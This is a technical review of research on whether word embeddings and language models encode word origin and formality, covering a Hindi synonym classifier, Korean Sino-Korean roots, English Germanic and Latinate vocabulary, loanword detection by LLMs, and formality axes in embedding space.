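### Why everyday words fail

The errors were concentrated in about a fifth of the words. The forest often misclassified words including "pani" (water), "sapna" (dream), "chitthi" (letter), "vastavikta" (reality) and even "aur" (and). It consistently classified both words correctly in some pairs, which concerned large social institutions: "rashtra" and "qaum" (nation), "dharm" and "mazhab" (religion), "sena" and "fauj" (army).

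The forest misclassified frequent words more often than rare ones, and it also did worse on words that were much more frequent than their synonym. "Desh" and "mulk" both mean "country", but "desh" accounts for about 98% of their combined uses. The forest often misclassified "desh" and reliably recognised "mulk". Bakowski suggests that frequent words have more senses and appear in more kinds of context, which makes their contexts less characteristic.

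The idea of lean (how much more often a word occurs in one kind of text than in the other) gives a more specific explanation. Suppose that half of the corpus prefers Sanskrit vocabulary and half prefers Perso-Arabic vocabulary, and that both halves mention countries equally often, say 1,000 times each. "Mulk" then accounts for about 44 of the 2,000 mentions. Even if all 44 fall in the Perso-Arabic half, writers there still use "desh" the other 956 times. "Mulk" has a lean of −1, the strongest possible. "Desh" has a lean of

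(1,000 − 956) / (1,000 + 956) = 0.02

In this set-up, the more common word's lean cannot exceed the rarer word's frequency divided by the more common word's frequency. "Desh" would co-occur only about 2% more often than chance with a strongly Sanskrit-leaning neighbour, one with a lean of 0.8, while "mulk" would co-occur 80% more often than chance with an equally strong Perso-Arabic-leaning neighbour. The origin of a synonym that dominates its pair is therefore hard to detect from co-occurrence, whether or not the word has many senses.

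The forest should do no better than chance on words with almost no lean. Bakowski also trained a forest without the 50 words that had produced the most errors, and its accuracy averaged 95%, which allows a rough check. The original forest got about 238 of the full 270 words right. If it did about as well as the second forest on the 220 easier words, it got about 209 of those right. That leaves 29 of the 50 hardest words, or 58%, which is close to chance. This is good evidence that the signal comes from context, since a probe that relied on something else would not be expected to fail on words like "aur".

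Bakowski also found Perso-Arabic words slightly easier to recognise. Sanskrit words caused 58% of the errors among the 20 hardest words, and his reading of example sentences suggested that Sanskrit words occur in broader contexts. In theory, a probe detects the rarer variety more easily, and Perso-Arabic vocabulary may well be rarer in formal Hindi. But a 58 to 42 split among 20 words could easily be chance, and the Sanskrit share fell to 52% among the 50 hardest words.

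### How far to trust the 88%

With 54 test words and a true accuracy of 88%, one run has a standard error of

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 54) = 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 88% gives 79% to 97%, which is nearly the range Bakowski reports for single runs. Repeating the split 100,000 times averages this variation away, but it adds no new words. Every run reuses the same 270, so the average describes those words very precisely and leaves open how well the forest would do on Hindi's other synonym pairs. Even if the 270 words count as independent of each other, the standard error is 2 points. If you count pairs instead, it is nearly 3. A fair reading is somewhere from the low 80s to the low 90s, for pairs that someone chose in the same way.

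Bakowski reports no run with shuffled labels, but chance is still an implausible explanation, because someone guessing on 54 words would have to score more than five standard errors above 50% to reach 88%. Tuning is also a minor concern. He chose 50 trees and a depth of five by comparing average scores over repeated runs, which can inflate the final figure if the same words were used for tuning and testing, but the scores barely changed beyond those settings.

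He describes the splits only as random, so a word and its synonym could fall on opposite sides. For a word in the test set, the probability that its partner is among the 216 training words is 216/269, or 80%, so about 43 of the 54 test words had a partner in training. This overlap should lower the score, though overlap usually inflates it, because the partner has a similar vector and the opposite label. A classifier relying on similarity would therefore give the test word the wrong origin. Keeping pairs together would probably leave the score unchanged or raise it a little.

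The lack of a comparison with frequency alone is a more serious gap. If one origin supplies most of the more common words, a classifier that knew only how often each word occurs could beat 50%, and Bakowski doesn't report how well such a classifier does. His correlations don't answer this, because they show which words the forest got wrong. There is some evidence against frequency as the main clue. A simple frequency rule would call words above some cut-off Sanskrit and words below it Perso-Arabic, or the reverse. If the cut-off lay between "desh" and "mulk", the rule would get both right or both wrong, whereas the forest tended to get one right and the other wrong. But that's a single pair, and running the baseline would take minutes.

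The 95% accuracy reached after deleting the 50 hardest words should not count as a better estimate, because Bakowski chose which words to delete by looking at the errors. A worthless classifier that always got the same 135 of the 270 words wrong would rise from 50% to 61% if 50 of those 135 were deleted. Bakowski suggests that the deleted words occurred in unusual contexts, but the contexts of words like "water" and "and" seem more likely to have been too ordinary. He also notes that the correlations between frequency and errors vanished after the deletion, but they were bound to weaken because the deletion removed most of the errors. To show that the method works better on marked vocabulary, he would have to choose the words by a rule fixed in advance, such as dropping every word more than ten times as common as its partner.

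### The second corpus

Bakowski repeated the study on hiTenTen13, a web corpus of about 350 million words, and compared the words that failed most often in each corpus. The Jaccard index of the two lists, which is the number of words on both divided by the number on either, was about 0.43. For two lists of 20 words, this means that 12 are on both, whereas two random lists of 20 drawn from the 270 words would share one or two.

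The two corpora are probably not independent, though. Bakowski says that the origin of the texts in the Bombay corpus is not given, but it can be traced. *The IIT Bombay English-Hindi Parallel Corpus* (Kunchukuttan, Mehta and Bhattacharyya, 2017), which Bakowski cites for the corpus, reports using about 44 million sentences of Hindi-only text from an existing collection. *HindEnCorp* (Bojar, Diatka and colleagues, 2014) describes that collection and counts 787 million tokens in it, close to Bakowski's 768 million. Most of the text came from general web crawls, and nearly half of the total (383.5 million tokens) came from a crawl in November and December 2013 with a program called SpiderLing. According to Sketch Engine's *hiTenTen*, which documents the second corpus, SpiderLing also collected hiTenTen13, in November 2013.

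No source states that the two crawls are the same, but their program and dates match and their sizes are similar, so the first corpus probably contains much of the second. If so, the Jaccard index mainly shows that the errors don't depend on the details of one training run. A real replication would need text from another source, and preferably new pairs, because both runs tested the same 270 words.

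### Origin, or something that goes with it

A word2vec vector can reflect a word's origin only through how present-day writers use the word, and several of their habits would produce the same 88%.

Because the words come in synonym pairs, each class contains a word for nation, a word for army and a word for blood, so the forest cannot have succeeded by learning that Sanskrit words are about religion and Perso-Arabic words about war. But two words with the same dictionary meaning can still occur in texts on different topics. Bakowski had already examined this in a chapter of *Between Language and Literature* (2024), a conference volume edited by Andrijanić and Browarczyk, by listing the words whose vectors are closest to those of the words in two pairs.

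For "rakt", the Sanskrit word for blood, the nearest words include "urine", "liver", "phlegm", "artery", "glucose" and "haemoglobin". For the Persian "khun" they include "meat", "tear", "pus", "body" and "sweat". "Rakt" evidently occurs a good deal in medical writing. (The figures are rough: Bakowski gives the similarity of "rakt" and "khun" as 0.67 in one list and 0.56 in the other, although the measure is the same in both directions.)

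Bakowski concludes that words of the same origin tend to be close to each other. This holds for "sansar", the Sanskrit word for world, since seven of its eight listed neighbours are Sanskrit. It does not hold for "khun", the Perso-Arabic word for blood. Only three of its eight neighbours are Perso-Arabic: "gosht" (meat), "mavad" (pus) and "jism" (body). "Lahu" (blood), a variant of "lahu", "ansu" (tear) and "pasina" (sweat) all come from Sanskrit through everyday speech. These are plain words, as "khun" is, which suggests that register affects the position of "khun" more than origin does.

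The forest's mistakes also suggest that it learned to detect formal Sanskritised prose. It often missed "pani", "sapna" and "aur", which are everyday words descended from Sanskrit. "Vastavikta" is a counterexample, since it is a learned Sanskrit formation and the forest often missed it too.

The forest could also be using religious associations. The neighbours of "sansar" include "creation" and "soul", and Bakowski connects the word with Hindu philosophy. "Duniya", the Arabic word for world, has "country", "life" and "time" among its neighbours. A forest that could identify words from religious texts would classify a number of Sanskrit words correctly, probably including "dharm", without any information about origin.

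The vectors may also depend on who writes the texts. Christine Everaert, whom Bakowski quotes in Andrijanić and Browarczyk's volume, found that some Perso-Arabic words are associated with Muslim authors or characters and some Sanskrit words with Hindu ones. Writers also use such words to suggest a character's background without stating it. If Muslim and Hindu writers tend to publish in different places or write about different things, the vectors would reflect a difference between the communities.

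Bakowski acknowledges that the classifier may be detecting social distinctions, such as class, that often correlate with a word's origin. But he also proposes that words of the same origin form their own networks of concepts, something like a shared frame of meaning. The results don't require that explanation, since any variable that divides the texts in the same way as origin would produce the same pattern. The study does support the more modest claim that these synonyms are not interchangeable in practice.

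### How to separate the explanations

Register is the easiest of the rivals to test, because Hindi has words in which register and origin point in opposite directions:

| | Learned or literary | Everyday |
|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit | rashtra (nation), rakt (blood) | pani (water), sapna (dream) |
| Perso-Arabic | kaynat (universe), qaum (nation) | khun (blood), duniya (world) |

You would train the classifier only on formal Sanskrit words and everyday Perso-Arabic ones, then test it on everyday Sanskrit words and literary Perso-Arabic ones. If it had learned origin, it would group "pani" with "rashtra" and score well above 50%, but if it had learned register, it would group "pani" with "khun" and score well below 50%. Random guessing on 100 test words has a standard error of 5 points, so a score of 80% or 20% would show which one it had learned. A score near 50% would be harder to interpret,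 since the two influences might cancel out or the everyday words might lean too weakly either way. Choosing test words that are not much more common than their synonyms would reduce the second problem.

Controlling for topic, religion and community means restricting the texts rather than the words. Bojar and colleagues list about 81 million tokens from crawls made up mainly of Hindi news articles, and about 16 million from Hindi Wikipedia. You could train word2vec on a single newspaper, or on Wikipedia's medical articles alone, and test whether the classifier still works. Smaller corpora give noisier vectors, so each score needs to be compared with the score for vectors trained on a random sample of the full corpus of the same size. If accuracy fell to 50% within every kind of text but stayed high in the mixed samples, differences between kinds of text would account for the 88%. If it stayed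 high everywhere, words of the same origin would have to occur together even within similar texts, perhaps in fixed phrases, and this would be the strongest evidence that the vectors encode origin itself.

Urdu offers another test, because its formal words are Perso-Arabic. One could train word2vec on Urdu text, rotate the vectors so that words shared with Hindi, such as "pani" and "aur", line up with their Hindi counterparts, and then apply the classifier trained on Hindi. If the classifier had learned to recognise formal prose, it would label Urdu's formal Perso-Arabic words as Sanskrit. If it labelled them correctly, register could not explain the result, but religion and community still could, since many Urdu writers are Muslim.

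## Word origin in Korean, English and ten other languages

Word2vec doesn't use spelling, so Bakowski's Hindi classifier had to rely on context. Most other studies of word origin don't isolate context in this way. Some use models with access to letters or syllables, some use only the sequence of sounds in a word, and some ask a language model which words a language has borrowed. Their scores range from almost zero to above 0.9, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers extracted the answers.

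### Chinese roots in Korean

More than 57% of Korean vocabulary is Sino-Korean, meaning it comes from Chinese. Koreans now write these words almost entirely in Hangul, their own alphabet, in which different Chinese roots often look identical. The syllable "saeng" comes from the Chinese character for life in "saengmyeong" (life) and "saengsan" (production), but from an unrelated character in "saengnyak" (omission). In *Beyond Distribution*, Jeon (2025) tested whether models trained only on Hangul text distinguish such roots.

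Jeon paired each of 100 two-syllable Sino-Korean nouns with a real neighbour and a fake one. Both neighbours have the noun's first syllable, so that syllable can't help a model tell them apart, but only the real one has the same Chinese root as the noun. For "saengmyeong", the real neighbour is "saengsan" and the fake one is "saengnyak". A model gets an item right if the noun's vector is closer to the real neighbour's than to the fake one's. Most of the fake neighbours also come from Chinese, so the test can't show whether the vectors separate Sino-Korean words from native ones, which would be the equivalent of the Hindi result.

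One of the two models was fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its syllables. The other was a version of BERT that treats each of these words as a single unit, without access to its syllables. Jeon averaged BERT's vectors for each word over its dictionary example sentences, about four per word.

BERT got 75% right and fastText 71%, where guessing would give 50%. With 100 items the standard error is a little over 4 points, so both models did clearly better than guessing, but the gap between them is too small to show that either is better.

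The most likely reason for their success is ordinary meaning. A root contributes meaning to the words that contain it. "Sinjak" (new work) and "sinip" (newcomer) both involve newness, so their vectors would be similar even if the model did not represent the root. A second experiment, which fits this explanation, listed the 600 nouns closest to each word, out of 19,591, and counted the nouns that appeared on both lists of a pair. With BERT, real pairs had about 114 nouns in common and fake pairs 41. But only 2.7% of the nouns shared by real pairs began with the root, against 1.5% for fake pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Jeon concludes that the models don't group words by root. That may be slightly too strong, since if a root begins 100 of the 19,591 nouns, those nouns would make up only 0.5% of a random list, compared with the 2.7% found for real pairs.

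Jeon's main conclusion is that most of the success was due to word frequency. Jeon supports this with a regression that predicts a pair's similarity from four properties, including how common the target noun is. For BERT's real pairs, more common targets had higher similarity, and no other property had a significant effect. The four properties together explained 20% of the variation. For fastText, the target's frequency had no significant effect.

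The target's frequency alone does not explain the 75%. Each target appears once with its real neighbour and once with its fake one, so its frequency is the same in both comparisons. Frequency might still widen the gap between the two similarities, because common words have better-trained vectors, but Jeon analysed real and fake pairs separately and did not test that. A regression on the gap would have tested it.

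### Sorting Korean nouns by sound

A Korean study, *음소배열제약 기반의 한국어 어종 분류* ("Phonotactic constraints in Korean lexical classification"), sorts words by origin without any context at all. It fits a logistic regression to the sound patterns of 87,131 nouns, with three classes: native, Sino-Korean and more recent loanwords. Its scores are F1 values, which combine precision P (the share of words given a label that deserve it) with recall R (the share of words deserving a label that get it):

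F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier reached 0.869 for Sino-Korean words and 0.859 for loanwords, but only 0.312 for native words.

That last figure may partly reflect the size of the native class. A classifier that finds 80% of native words and wrongly calls 10% of the others native has an F1 of 0.84 if native words make up half the list, but 0.59 if they make up a tenth. But a second test, which does not depend on class sizes, gave the same pattern. When 64 Korean speakers judged the origin of made-up words, they responded to the sound cues for Sino-Korean words and loanwords but not to those for native words.

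Because Hangul spells out sounds, a probe for Sino-Korean origin that uses fastText embeddings could score well from syllables alone. Native words would make a better test because their sounds are only weak evidence of their origin. A probe that identified them reliably would need other information, most likely from context.

### Germanic and Latinate words in English

Most English words are either Germanic, from sources that include Old English and Old Norse, or Latinate, from Latin and French. *Unsupervised Classification of English Words Based on Phonological Information* (Morita and O'Donnell, 2025) showed that a program can partly recover this division from sound, without origin labels. The program received phonetic transcriptions of 38,731 words, with the stress marks removed, and chose how many clusters to make.

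Each cluster has its own table of how likely a sound is after the two before it. The probability of a word with sounds x₁, x₂ and so on is the product

P(word | cluster) = Π P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁, cluster)

Adding clusters always improves the fit to the words, because each table can be more specialised. The program therefore uses a prior that makes groupings with many clusters less probable, and it searches for the grouping that best balances fit against this prior.

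The analysis produced two large clusters, of 23,354 and 15,174 words, and a tiny one of 203 words ending in "-ity". Morita and O'Donnell then looked up the origins of 14,172 of the words in Wikipedia's lists. Words from Old English, Old Norse and Dutch mostly fell into the first large cluster, and words from Latin mostly fell into the second. French words split almost evenly between the two.

Overall, the clusters match the words' origins better than chance, but only modestly. The V-measure, which is 1 when clusters and origins coincide exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.198. None of 100,000 random shufflings of the origins scored as high. A two-way classifier that is right about 76% of the time on two equally large classes would get roughly the same score.

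Some of the strongest cues to the Latinate cluster are pieces of suffixes, such as the sounds that end "nation" and "vision". An unstressed first vowel, as in "donate", is also a cue. Cues to the Germanic cluster include the "th" of "mother" and the ending of "sleep" and "deep". English spelling preserves most of these patterns, so a probe that recovers Latinate origin from fastText vectors may be detecting little more than spellings such as "-tion".

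The sound clusters also predict which verbs can take two objects better than true origin does. English speakers can say "John offered the drivers fifty dollars" but not "John donated the drivers fifty dollars", and linguists have traced the difference to the Latinate origin of verbs like "donate". The clusters predicted which verbs allow the first pattern with 87% accuracy, against 70% for actual etymology, because most of the Latinate verbs that allow it sound Germanic. Present-day speakers, who mostly don't know where a word came from, seem to follow the sound. Vectors trained only on context can therefore encode origin, or the sound pattern that now stands in for it, because word2vec can pick up that "donate" needs "to" before its recipient and "offer" does not.

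### The missing English experiment

No published study appears to have trained a context-only classifier on Germanic and Latinate English words. Bakowski suggests doing this as the next step for his method, using the Old English and Norman French layers of English vocabulary.

The experiment would take little work because GloVe vectors and etymological dictionaries already exist, but it would need more care than the Hindi version. Latinate suffixes such as "-ation" form abstract nouns, so a probe on a random word list could score well by recognising abstract nouns from their contexts. Pairs with the same part of speech, such as "begin" and "commence", would remove that clue. Latinate words also tend to be more formal, so, as in Hindi, the test set should include words whose origin and register conflict, such as everyday verbs from French ("pay", "try", "cry") and elevated ones from Old English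 ("bestow", "beseech").

### Asking language models which words are loans

*Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (Sousa Silva and Ahmadi, 2025) tested how well three language models could list the loanwords in sentences from ten languages, with and without examples and under three different instructions. Average F1 against the annotators' labels was 0.466 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.410 for GPT-4.1 and 0.231 for the small Llama 3 8B. Much stronger models have come out since.

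Some of the low scores come from disagreement about what a loanword is. Sousa Silva and Ahmadi count it as a mistake when a model lists the Portuguese "filosofia" (philosophy) or the French "mazout" (fuel oil) as a loanword, although "filosofia" goes back to Greek and "mazout" comes from Russian. The annotators evidently left out words that speakers now feel to be native. This may be why an instruction that defined loanwords by their history gave the lowest average, 0.337, while one with no definition gave 0.398. In one set-up, Llama's score fell almost to zero, probably because it stopped formatting its answers as a list and the scoring program counted them as empty.

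*Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) found even less ability to identify word origin. The study took 1,000 Luxembourgish words each of native, French and German origin from news articles and asked three models to classify them, with English as a fourth option that was always wrong. Accuracy was between 24.5% and 34.7%. Always answering "French" would have scored about 33%. The smallest model labelled nearly a third of the words English.

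Accuracy rose to between 71% and 81% when the prompt included dictionary and word-pattern information about the word. That information often named the source language, so the models were partly copying the answer. The information also drew on the same inventory of patterns that had produced the correct labels, so the test is somewhat circular.

### Why a near-zero score proves so little

Sousa Silva and Ahmadi also tested four encoders, models such as BERT that compute a vector for each piece of a text. They tested them before and after fine-tuning (further training on sentences with the loanwords marked). The table gives F1 for the best prompted model and two of the encoders, XLM-RoBERTa (large version) and ELECTRA.

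| Language | Gemini, prompted | XLM-RoBERTa, untrained on the task | XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | ELECTRA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.557 | 0.016 | 0.935 | 0.924 |
| Italian | 0.516 | 0.015 | 0.934 | 0.831 |
| Spanish | 0.486 | 0.016 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| German | 0.168 | 0.008 | 0.881 | 0.688 |
| Greek | 0.513 | 0.000 | 0.848 | 0.423 |
| Icelandic | 0.382 | 0.003 | 0.844 | 0.752 |
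| Russian | 0.502 | 0.057 | 0.829 | 0.504 |
| Chinese | 0.697 | 0.004 | 0.815 | 0.244 |
| Portuguese | 0.350 | 0.019 | 0.775 | 0.676 |
| Northern Kurdish | 0.489 | 0.028 | 0.735 | 0.622 |
| Average | 0.466 | 0.017 | 0.851 | 0.648 |

Without fine-tuning, the four encoders' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.020. These low scores don't show that the encoders' vectors lack information about word origin, because Sousa Silva and Ahmadi turned the vectors into labels with a fixed rule based on how the encoder splits words into pieces and where the pieces begin and end. They did not fit the rule to any examples of loanwords, so it could not have found a direction in the vectors that distinguishes loanwords, even if one existed.

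An F1 of 0.02 reflects a bad rule, because blind guessing can score higher. If one word in twenty is a loanword, a program that labels every word a loanword has a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.10.

The high scores after fine-tuning don't settle the question either. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's vectors, so the information in them may have come from the labelled sentences. Sousa Silva and Ahmadi trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, and they do not report keeping the loanwords in the two parts separate, so memorised words may also have raised the scores.

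The ELECTRA scores suggest that the models relied heavily on the surface form of words. Sousa Silva and Ahmadi call ELECTRA multilingual, but the version they name is Google's standard one, which learned from English text. It can have learned very little about the contexts in which French words occur, yet after fine-tuning it scored 0.924 on French, about as well as XLM-RoBERTa. Knowing English helps here because French loanwords such as "deal" are ordinary English words. In Chinese, Greek and Russian, whose scripts hide that resemblance, it scored only 0.244, 0.423 and 0.504.

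A probe on the unchanged encoder would fill the gap between the fixed rule and fine-tuning if researchers tested it on unseen words and compared it with a classifier given only the letters.

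## Formal and informal vocabulary

Dictionaries give a word's origin but at most a rough label for its formality, so researchers ask people to rate how formal words are. They use the ratings to check whether a direction in the vectors matches perceived formality. This is difficult to check in English because formal words also tend to be long, rare and Latinate.

### How people rate words

In *Inducing Lexical Style Properties for Paraphrase and Genre Differentiation*, Pavlick and Nenkova (2015) defined formal language as the way you talk to a superior and casual language as the way you talk to friends. They treated complexity as a separate scale, running from language for children and non-native speakers to language for academics and experts. For each scale, they drew 1,000 words and short phrases at random from their corpora, and seven online workers placed each one on a slider from 0 to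 100.

Each worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of the other workers' ratings. The workers largely agreed that "proceedings" and "scrutiny" are formal and "pretty much" is casual, but they disagreed about "his speech".

Pavlick and Nenkova also scored phrases without raters, by comparing speeches in the European Parliament with recorded telephone conversations:

formality(w) = log ( P(w | Parliament) / P(w | both corpora together) )

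If the two corpora had the same number of words, the score would equal log(1 + a(w)), where a(w) is the word's lean. The actual corpora had about 7 million and 2 million words, which changes the scores but hardly affects the ranking of words. The scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.655, about as well as a single worker's ratings did. This is direct evidence that lean corresponds to perceived formality. For complexity, scored by comparing ordinary Wikipedia with its simplified edition, the correlation was only 0.443.

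Formality and complexity overlap heavily. When workers rated 900 whole sentences on both, the ratings correlated at 0.7. There are exceptions, such as "Has Dr. Miller left the courtroom?", which is formal but simple.

### An axis from five pairs of words

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tested axis projection on ratings from Pavlick and Nenkova. They kept single words on which the raters agreed fairly well, 1,274 for formality and 1,160 for complexity. Their formality axis is the average vector difference across five word pairs: winner/recipient, terrible/disastrous, membership/affiliation, highest/paramount and test/verify. The complexity pairs include work/employment and train/railway.

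The evaluation measured how often the axis put two words in the same order as the raters did, where guessing gives about 50%. A second kind of axis combined the seed pairs with the ratings of the training words. The contextual models were BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. For these models, each word's vector was the average of its vectors in sentences containing it.

| | Formality, seeds only | Formality, seeds and ratings | Complexity, seeds only | Complexity, seeds and ratings |
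|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 73% | 69% | 74% | 72% |
| BERT | 64% | 69% | 69% | 72% |
| RoBERTa | 67% | 71% | 74% | 73% |
| Word frequency alone | 63% | | 65% | |

Five word pairs are enough for GloVe to outperform word frequency by about ten points. Adding human ratings improved the contextual models' results on formality but slightly worsened GloVe's.

The ratings reduced the squared error from 60.5 to 1.6 for formality with GloVe and from 31.5 to 1.2 for complexity. But Erk and Apidianaki rescaled the ratings to have a variance of 1, so a program that gave every word the average rating would have a squared error of about 1. They also fitted a regression line to put the seed-based scores on the raters' scale. A line fitted to about a thousand words should not have a squared error of 60, so that figure probably reflects a problem in the rescaling. The order of the words is therefore a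 better guide than the squared error.

An axis fitted to the ratings without any seeds did badly, at 53% for formality with GloVe. Erk and Apidianaki blame overfitting, and show that on other data, with about 50 words in most sets, the method fits even scrambled ratings perfectly. That explanation is weaker for formality, where there were about 1,000 training words for 300 numbers. The formula they minimise may be the real cause:

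Σ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)²

Here wᵢ is a word's vector, yᵢ is its rating and f is the axis. The sum is zero for any ratings if f, c and b are all zero, so the ratings alone don't force the method to find a useful direction. Ridge regression doesn't have this problem and would be a fairer test of what the ratings add.

### Single words and whole sentences

Erk and Apidianaki got their best formality score from GloVe, a static model, although contextual models usually beat static vectors on language tasks. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) had found a similar pattern in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models’ Embedding Space*, using seven seed pairs per feature. Their program had to pick the more formal, complex or figurative of two texts with roughly the same meaning. It scored each text by averaging its words' cosines with the feature's axis.

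| Task | Word frequency | Best static | Best contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, words and phrases | 61.0% | 76.8% | 68.7% |
| Formality, sentences | 41.4% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| Complexity, words and phrases | 83.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Complexity, sentences | 51.0% | 60.0% | 76.5% |
| Figurative language, sentences | 49.7% | 54.3% | 72.9% |

Contextual models have a clear advantage on sentences, especially with figurative language, since "adhere" is a metaphor in "adhere to the rules" but not in "adhere to the wall". With isolated words, they have no context to use. The models that did best on the formality of short texts did so in their first layers, before they had processed much context.

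Lyu and colleagues suspected a second cause, that these models' vectors crowd into a narrow cone. A few dimensions have such large values that they dominate every cosine, so even unrelated words look similar. One remedy is to subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed here from just the 14 seed texts. When the program scored each text by its most formal word instead of the average, standardizing the vectors this way raised the best contextual result on short texts from 71.7% to 80.9%, against 76.0% for GloVe. With averaging, the two kinds of vector scored about the same. The contextual vectors therefore contain the information about single words, but plain cosine was a poor way to extract it.

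### Why distant words reveal style

In *Unsupervised Learning of Style-sensitive Word Vectors* (2018), Akama, Watanabe and colleagues started from the observation that speakers tend to keep one style throughout an utterance. A word's grammar and meaning show mainly in the words right next to it, but its style should show just as well in words further away.

Akama and colleagues tested this on about 30 million utterances by characters in Japanese web stories. These characters speak very differently from each other. A samurai uses "sessha" for "I", while a rough young man uses "ore". The researchers trained a version of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and varied only which neighbours it averaged.

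| Neighbours used | Style | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five words away | 0.121 | 0.278 | 86.3% |
| The whole utterance | 0.366 | 0.240 | 85.3% |
| Only words more than five away | 0.561 | 0.159 | 59.4% |

The first two columns show correlations between word-vector similarity and human judgments of similarity in style or meaning. The last shows the share of a word's five nearest neighbours that are the same part of speech. Discarding the nearest context words made the vectors much better at style and much worse at grammar. The style scores cover only clear cases, because Akama and colleagues kept just the 399 of 1,000 word pairs on which more than ten of 15 raters agreed whether the styles were alike.

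The formula for register explains the result because the ratio 1 + a(w) a(c) doesn't depend on how far apart two words are, as long as the register stays the same between them. Grammatical links fade within a few words, so dropping the near neighbours removes most of the grammatical signal and leaves the register signal as strong as before.

But topic, like style, lasts through an utterance. Akama and colleagues split each vector into a half trained on all neighbouring words and a half trained only on near ones. As they had hoped, the first half put "sessha" close to the samurai's verb "de gozaru", but it also put Santa close to reindeer, which is a similarity of topic. They suggest also using whole conversations as context, since two speakers often share a topic but not a style.

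An older method used the widest window, the whole document. In *Automatic Acquisition of Lexical Formality*, Brooke, Wang and Hirst (2010) counted which words occur in the same documents and compressed the resulting table to a few numbers per word. With 20 numbers per word, computed from blogs, their method picked the more formal of two near-synonyms 81.9% of the time.

The window also matters for the Hindi study, which used five words on either side. Retraining the vectors with a much wider window should maintain or raise the classifier's accuracy if the classifier relied on register or topic, but lower it if the classifier relied on fixed phrases.

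### Embeddings from one register

A corpus drawn from a single register varies little in formality, so vectors trained on it can record little of that variation, and its words may appear in different contexts than they do elsewhere. Dunn, Li and Sastre (2022), in *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures*, trained separate fastText vectors on web pages, tweets and Wikipedia in 17 languages, with up to 100 million words from each source. For 1,000 common words in each language, they counted how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in two sets of vectors.

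In Finnish, the web and Twitter vectors shared 24.8% of neighbours, the web and Wikipedia vectors 19.6%, and the Twitter and Wikipedia vectors 14.3%. Within a single source, vectors trained on 90 million and on 100 million words shared between 57% and 66% on average across the languages. Two separate samples from the same source would share fewer, because here the smaller corpus is largely contained in the larger one. With samples of a million words, Italian vectors from the same source shared 17% to 26%.

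Better evidence that the source matters is that corpora with more similar word or letter-sequence frequencies also tended to produce more similar vectors. Dunn and colleagues compared the frequencies before training any vectors, then correlated the two kinds of similarity in each language. Each correlation covers only three pairs of sources, so it means little alone, since random numbers would give a correlation above 0.73 about a quarter of the time. But at 100 million words the correlation was at least 0.73 in all 17 languages and averaged 0.94.

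These differences are not necessarily differences in formality. Wikipedia and Twitter also differ in subject matter and in who writes, and counting shared neighbours can't separate these factors. A formality axis built from the same seed words can give different scores on vectors from different sources, so it is worth checking that the corpus contains both formal and casual text.

### Style without topic

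Pavlick and Nenkova's automatic scores rate "birthday" as very casual and "United Nations" as very formal, although writers use these words because of their topic, not their style. To control for topic, Pavlick and Nenkova used only words that have paraphrases, since choosing "immense" over "big" reveals style whatever the text is about. This lowered the correlation between their scores and human ratings of sentence formality from 0.44 to 0.18. For whole genres, each represented by 20 sentences, the correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.63. Part of the loss is probably noise, since a single sentence contains few words with paraphrases, but the original scores evidently also benefited from topic.

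Niu and Carpuat (2017), in *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases*, applied the same idea to word vectors. They looked for style in the differences between the vectors of paraphrases, where most of the meaning cancels out, and found that the resulting dimensions helped predict formality.

Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) varied the topic and style of whole texts separately in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*. They took 73 texts from each of two books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells the story of a quarrel on a bus in dozens of styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Novels in Three Lines* covers many news events in one ironic style. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's various styles. This gave them all four combinations of fixed and varied topic and style, in French and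 English.

Researchers computed vectors for French and English texts with 12 embedding models, compressed them to two dimensions and measured how far each set of texts spread from its centre. The set with many topics and one style spread more than the set with one topic and many styles in nine of the 12 models in French and 11 in English. The effect of style was less consistent. In six models, English versions of a story about a bus in 73 styles spread significantly less than versions all written in Fénéon's style. Some of this may come from GPT-4o's rewriting or from the compression, which distorts distances. Either way, you can't assume that a general-purpose embedding places texts by style.

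Other researchers train embeddings specifically for style, usually by placing texts with the same style close together and others farther apart. If the matching texts also share a topic, the model can succeed by learning topic instead. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with artificial examples that vary in style but keep the same content. Icard and colleagues describe an earlier remedy by Wegmann and colleagues, who used texts from the same conversation to control for content and got vectors that represented style more independently of content. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark that compares style embeddings with general-purpose ones, includes a model trained with content words hidden at random.

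### Long, rare and Latinate

Formality correlates with more than topic. In all five of Erk and Apidianaki's formality pairs, the formal word comes from Latin or French and is longer than its partner, by two letters on average. It is usually rarer as well. In all five of their complexity pairs, the complex word is also the longer one. An axis built from such seeds points towards long, rare, Latinate words as much as towards formal ones. GloVe does not use spelling, but length and origin correlate with frequency, topic and grammatical habits, which affect a word's neighbours.

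The published scores limit how much of the result rarity can explain. In Lyu and colleagues' test on short texts, frequency picked the more formal text in 61.0% of pairs and GloVe did so in 76.8%. GloVe must therefore have been right on at least two-fifths of the pairs that frequency got wrong (15.8 of 39.0 points), and an axis that measured only rarity would get none of those. For complexity, the same calculation gives about a tenth (1.6 of 16.8 points), so that axis may measure little besides rarity.

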